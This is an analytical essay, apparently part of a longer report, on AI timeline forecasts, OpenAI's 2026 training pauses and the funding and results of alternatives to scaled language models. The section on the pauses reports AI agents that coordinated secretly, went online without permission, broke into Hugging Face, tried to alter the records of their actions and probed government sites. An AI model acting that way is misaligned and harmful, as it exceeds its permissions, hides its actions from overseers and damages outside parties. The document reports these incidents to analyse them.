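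The forecast excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown, which protects it if one happens. This is reasonable, just as a doctor can say how an illness will develop without treatment. But a conditional forecast is easy to misquote. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25 percent. The overall chance is then 47.5 percent, so a headline that gives 60 percent without mentioning the condition is too high.

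The forecasters could also use the exclusion to excuse a wrong prediction. If the superhuman researcher arrives in spring 2028 after a few months of scattered pauses, they could say that their condition wasn't met, and critics could say that the pauses were too minor to count. The forecasters could prevent most of that argument by specifying in advance how long a slowdown must last and how many companies must take part.

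### What prompted OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted some of its training twice between August and October 2026. Judging by the record, it did so mainly because of incidents rather than such warnings.

Before the first pause, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents working separately on tests of their hacking ability. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and slowed work on it.

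OpenAI announced a broader pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also link the pause to the Hugging Face incident.

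The second pause followed another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, so it began around the time of the escape and before that disclosure, which makes bad publicity a less likely cause.

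Warnings may still have contributed. On September 9, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said laboratories might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Two days later, news reports said Altman had told employees he was considering a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the security incidents. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which gave the company a commercial reason to talk about slowing down.

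Both pauses came before the November update, so neither was a response to it. Earlier warnings had not been enough on their own to bring about a pause. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and no leading laboratory did. In 2026 OpenAI paused within weeks of a break-in. The incidents determined when the pauses happened, though the warnings probably made them easier to propose and defend.

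Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress toward AGI for that long, this would equal an *f* of about −0.006 in the model above, compared with −0.2 in the table. The pauses could influence policy for longer. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and governments.

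### Whether early dates fuel a race

Critics of short timelines argue that a warning can speed up the development it is meant to slow. In 2018, the philosopher Stephen Cave and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the related argument that merely describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could make countries less cautious. *Situational Awareness* described such a race and also urged the United States to stay ahead of China.

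Some warnings about AI have probably sped up its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind get early funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed provoking a critic, but he was in a position to know why people founded OpenAI.

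An early date also means that a laboratory loses more by pausing alone. If AGI is ten years away, a three-month pause uses up 2.5 percent of the remaining time. If it is one year away, the same pause uses up 25 percent, and a rival that keeps working may get there first. A short timeline therefore strengthens the case for a joint pause but makes it riskier for a single company to pause. Governments face a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage, and that rivals who fear this could threaten or attack it first. Someone who wants to win could take this warning as a reason to hurry.

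Kokotajlo and colleagues defend publishing *AI 2027* by saying that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", that they aim for accuracy, and that concrete predictions let others check who was right. They compare their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which can reveal problems while there is still time to prepare. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues treat the early date as the reason a pause is urgent, so withholding the date would weaken their case for one.

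The forecasters have a stronger case when the audience is the laboratories, which had announced their own ambitions and know more about their progress than outsiders do. Legislators and voters learn much more from a public forecast than OpenAI does. But investors and foreign governments learn from it too, and they could respond by trying to get ahead. A leader can also want to win without believing in an early date. According to Condon, President Donald Trump considers fears about AI overblown, but in September 2026 he still rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

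## Funding and results for rival approaches since 2024

Investors have funded alternatives despite the belief in scaling. By late 2026, three companies whose founders wanted something other than ever larger language models had raised $9–10 billion. These sums are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the fourth link, in which rivals weaken because resources go elsewhere. But almost all of this money went to a few famous people, so it is weak evidence of how other researchers with unusual ideas are doing.

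The alternatives also differ in how much of the standard approach they change. Some researchers keep the usual training but redesign the network, others give the network something different to learn, and a few work mostly outside deep learning.

### New network designs

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. That is 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. A state-space model instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state:

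new state = *keep* × old state + *add* × new token

Training determines *keep* and *add*. In Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, both values also depend on the current token, so the network can hold on to a name and ignore filler. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so these models have trouble finding one number in a long phone book.

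*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually fair test, funded by Nvidia. It compared a transformer with a newer version of Mamba, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Each run took more than half as much computation as training GPT-3. The pure Mamba model, a state-space model, did about as well as the transformer on many tasks but worse when it had to copy or look up information. A hybrid in which only 7 percent of the layers compared tokens directly beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

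Several companies have since released hybrids, including AI21, IBM, Alibaba and Nvidia. The Chinese company MiniMax released one in January 2025 but went back to ordinary transformer layers that October. It explained that the hybrid's weakness in multi-step reasoning had become clear only at larger scale.

Startups in this area have raised moderate sums. Liquid AI, an MIT spinoff, raised $250 million in December 2024, and Cartesia, which uses state-space models for speech, announced a $100 million round in October 2025. These figures exclude work inside large companies, which don't report how many people they assign to it. New designs that fit existing chips and training methods are clearly attracting interest.

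### World models and other training aims

A language model learns to predict text, while a world model learns to predict what happens in a physical or simulated environment. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris, wants an AI agent that can "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works roughly like this:

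1. One network turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
2. It does the same for a part of the video that the predictor can't see, such as the next second.
3. A second network predicts the hidden part's summary from the visible part's. For a robot, it also takes the planned movement into account.
4. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one.

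A program that predicts every pixel of a video has to work out how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA predicts a summary of the video instead, which can leave out the leaves. If it produced the same summary for every video, its predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless, so researchers have to add safeguards to prevent this.

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more from watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from text. LeCun has used a figure of 2 megabytes a second for the data the eyes send the brain. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice the text Meta used to train Llama 3. But successive images are nearly identical, so counting bytes exaggerates how much new information the child receives.

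The best-known published result predates AMI Labs and comes from V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, in laboratories absent from the training data. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle.

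Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, cofounded World Labs in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. The company released a model called Atlas to developers in November 2026, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Batch. By then it had agreed to sell itself to the chip maker AMD for $8.2 billion in shares. World Labs (2026) said it was selling because it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware".

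Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is harder to classify because it keeps its method secret. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that outside experts believed SSI's first model could update its parameters while reading new material. Today's language models stop changing their parameters when training ends. An investor had said the model would come out within days, but it seems not to have been publicly released by early December.

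| Company | Money raised | Public results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Research preprints from LeCun's circle |
| World Labs | About $1 billion before the sale | Atlas and an earlier product, Marble |
| SSI | $7–8 billion | No published research as of August |

The range for SSI reflects conflicting reports. Calcalist says it had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026, and Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) cites Reuters for the size of Nvidia's stake. Globes puts the total at $7 billion. The statement that SSI had published nothing in two years comes from 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. World-model companies are secretive too. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that even their suppliers and partners sometimes didn't know what they intended to sell, perhaps because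 the startups feared competitors would copy them.

In his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, the money the three companies have raised would pay for one and a half to two years of OpenAI's experiments. The $8.2 billion for World Labs doesn't change this, because AMD's shares go to the startup's owners, not to research.

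Chip makers have become important investors in these companies. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested in SSI and builds its own world models, and that AMD's chief executive was an early investor in World Labs. A chip maker profits from any approach that needs a lot of its chips, and Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying processors. These investors would have much less reason to support an approach that needed few GPUs or a different type of chip.

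### Approaches outside deep learning

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, solves olympiad geometry problems this way. A language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and a symbolic program works out everything that follows from it. The system solved 25 of 30 problems, while the best earlier method, Wu's algebraic method from the 1970s, had solved 10.

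A few months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested the old method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI* and found that it solved 15 of the problems. Combined with other symbolic techniques, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop in at most five minutes each. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. The neural network still helped, but the original comparison had made the symbolic approach look much weaker than it was because nobody had put much effort into the baseline.

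Program synthesis means searching for a short program that explains a few examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, cofounded a company called Ndea in January 2025 to combine this search with deep learning. Google has pursued a related idea with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) credit this work with faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to circuits in production chips.

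Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips are designed to save energy by imitating nerve cells. Their units send a pulse only when something changes, so the inactive parts use little power. In 2024 Intel delivered the largest such system at the time, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Unconventional AI, a startup that wants to build computers as efficient as the brain, raised $475 million in December 2025. That is a large first round, but far less than a graphics-chip maker spends on research in a year. Programmers also have few tools for such hardware, a disadvantage Hooker described in her account of the hardware lottery.

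Approaches further from the mainstream therefore tend to receive less funding. World models are an exception. They have attracted more money from startup investors than new network designs, because the large laboratories do much of the work on new designs themselves. Work that makes little use of neural networks receives the least funding. Most of the successes above combine symbolic methods with a neural network.

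### How much compute a fair test needs

Whether these sums are enough depends on how much it costs to test an idea. Sutskever told Patel that it costs much less than people assume. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, which Sutskever equates to about two of today's. He agrees that building the best possible system takes far more compute, but thinks researchers don't need that much to show that a new idea works.

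Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it because it kept working as compute increased. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would break down. Sutskever answered that SSI's research budget is closer to its competitors' than it looks, since they spend most of their money on serving customers and split the rest among many projects.

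Sutskever's examples have a selection problem. AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they worked, and researchers could see that they worked using only a few machines. Any idea that needed 10,000 GPUs to produce good results in 2017 would be missing from his list.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, provide evidence for both men's views. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost only about $294,000. But that training started from a base model that had cost around $6 million, and DeepSeek's researchers reported that the method had not meaningfully improved two smaller models. A group that had tested the method only on small models might have given up.

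A small example shows why size matters. Suppose the error of an established method A and a rival B falls with compute as follows, with the smallest experiment counted as 1:

error of A = compute^(−0.05)

error of B = 1.2 × compute^(−0.07)

| Compute | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 9,100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Anyone who compares the two at a single small size will reject B. A researcher who can afford experiments up to 100 could still see that B's error fell by 28 percent and A's by only 21 percent, and predict that B will overtake A. So a fair test requires several sizes and careful measurement, but not always the largest computer. If the researcher knows B's exponent only to within 0.01, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 400 to 80 million, and an investor would want a narrower estimate before paying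 for the large run.

SSI has since moved closer to Patel's position. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that its investment and new chips would increase SSI's compute tenfold. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI said it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". This fits Sutskever's view that a modest budget is enough to discover something promising, but it also suggests that his original $3 billion was not enough to develop it fully.

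### When a large laboratory adopts the idea

Rival ideas that work often end up inside the systems they were supposed to replace. State-space models began as university research, and the experiments in the Mamba paper stopped at about 3 billion parameters. A leading conference rejected the paper in early 2024. By March, AI21 had built Mamba layers into a 52-billion-parameter model. Companies therefore recognized the idea's value faster than academic reviewers did, the opposite of what the starvation claim predicts.

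Searching through possible steps was a central technique of symbolic AI, and critics complained that language models answered without doing anything similar. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 addressed part of this complaint in September 2024. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult high-school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. But Sutskever had led the early research at OpenAI, so the idea did not have to win acceptance from outside the company.

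Both improvements were then described as part of scaling. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list reasoning under "test-time scaling", which means using more compute to answer each question. They also multiply yearly growth rates for cheaper hardware (1.5), investment (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get the growth in effective compute, about tenfold a year. A reader who sees only that total could easily credit all of it to larger computers, although Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and new paradigms as separate routes to more advanced AI.

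Large laboratories do adopt some ideas from outside, but mostly ones they can add to what they already have, so other approaches may still be underfunded. A few engineers can replace some layers of a transformer and test the change with one comparison. Replacing text prediction or GPUs would make much of a company's data, software and equipment less useful, so the company will demand far stronger evidence, which is expensive to produce.

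A rival method can still be compared with scaling after large laboratories adopt it, as long as forecasters agree in advance on what counts as scaling. In the Nvidia experiment, the hybrid and the transformer had equal size and data, so scale can't explain the hybrid's lead. Suppose SSI releases a model that keeps learning after training, and a year later every large laboratory has copied it. If models with fixed parameters and ten times the compute never showed the same gains, those gains should be credited to the new method, even if the laboratories go on to scale it up.

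Whether a rival approach was starved of resources depends on whether people could get money, colleagues and equipment before their idea had succeeded. This is also a separate question from credit.

### Researchers without famous founders

SSI has raised $7 billion and hired just over 50 people, which comes to more than $100 million per employee. The US National Science Foundation's main award for early-career faculty usually pays around half a million dollars over five years, so the same money would fund about 14,000 awards. By Kitcher's reasoning about the division of labor, spreading even a small part of it over many independent groups would be good insurance, but investors have little reason to do so. They can't own a share of most academic ideas, and they rely on a founder's record instead of evidence about the method.

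Some public money goes to unconventional ideas. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £42 million to a program that aims to make AI hardware 1,000 times cheaper, including through new kinds of computing. Funding agencies don't seem to publish separate figures for conventional and unconventional AI projects, or any figures for the proposals they reject. As with Alzheimer's research, such figures would also leave out people who never applied.

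The typical academic researcher surveyed in 2024 had about four GPUs. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) worked out how to use four GPUs to train a 1-billion-parameter language model in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. The four-GPU run uses more than 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the original transformer paper, so most university groups could repeat experiments like those that introduced the transformer. But a training run of 10^26 operations, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, is more than 50,000 times larger than the four-GPU run.

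In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, working alone with four GPUs, developed the Tiny Recursive Model. It has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer by running the same small network repeatedly. It scored 6 to 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the set of puzzles, compared with 3 percent for OpenAI's o3. The comparison favors the small model because she trained it only on puzzles of this kind, while o3 can do many other tasks. Large models have since scored over 95 percent. Her approach received attention but has not been tested with investment comparable to that in large models, so nobody knows what it would achieve.

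Doctoral students' choice of topics determines which approaches will have experienced researchers in five years, but there is little systematic evidence about how they choose. According to ABC News, Louis Castricato had studied language models for eight years when he concluded that only applications were left to work on. He quit his doctoral studies at Brown University and founded Overworld, a tiny startup that builds world models for video games. His case shows that crowding can push people out of a popular field, as Kitcher's model predicts. But he left academic research to make the switch, and most new AI doctorate holders join companies whose managers choose the topics.

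The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the starvation claim. Researchers without famous founders can usually afford to try an unusual idea once, on a small scale. They have much more trouble funding the medium-sized experiments that would show whether the idea deserves a large one. In the example above, B would start to look better than A at that medium scale.

### AI agents as research labor

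AI research agents, programs that write code and run experiments on their own, could make neglected approaches easier to try. Much of the difficulty is engineering, such as rewriting software for a different chip, and agents are already good at this kind of work. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If an agent could do similar work for capsule networks or neuromorphic chips, a small group would no longer need years to build the tools that transformers already have.

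Coming up with a good new idea is a different task. AlphaEvolve has found better methods, but it relies on a program that scores each attempt. A neglected approach may lack a useful score because it can look worse than the established method until the experiments get larger, like B in the earlier example.

Anthropic reported that AI did about a quarter of its research and development work in August 2026. People still supervised that work at a high level, so the report doesn't show whether agents can choose a promising new direction. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

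Better agents would not necessarily widen the search. Ten independent projects with a 10 percent chance each have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten use copies of the same model and get the same idea from it, the chance is only 10 percent. With real agents, the chance would be somewhere in between, since different instructions and experimental results would lead them in different directions. But they have learned from a literature in which transformers and language models are by far the most common subjects, so they may favor those subjects too.

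Agents also need compute for their experiments, and the laboratories that own the most capable agents have the strongest reason to use them on their existing systems. A company that gains 20 percent from a safe improvement can measure the benefit within weeks. Agents could still help outsiders more than the leaders if public models become good enough at research, because a university group with four GPUs gains more from extra labor than a company that already employs thousands of engineers. The group would still need money for the middle-sized experiments.
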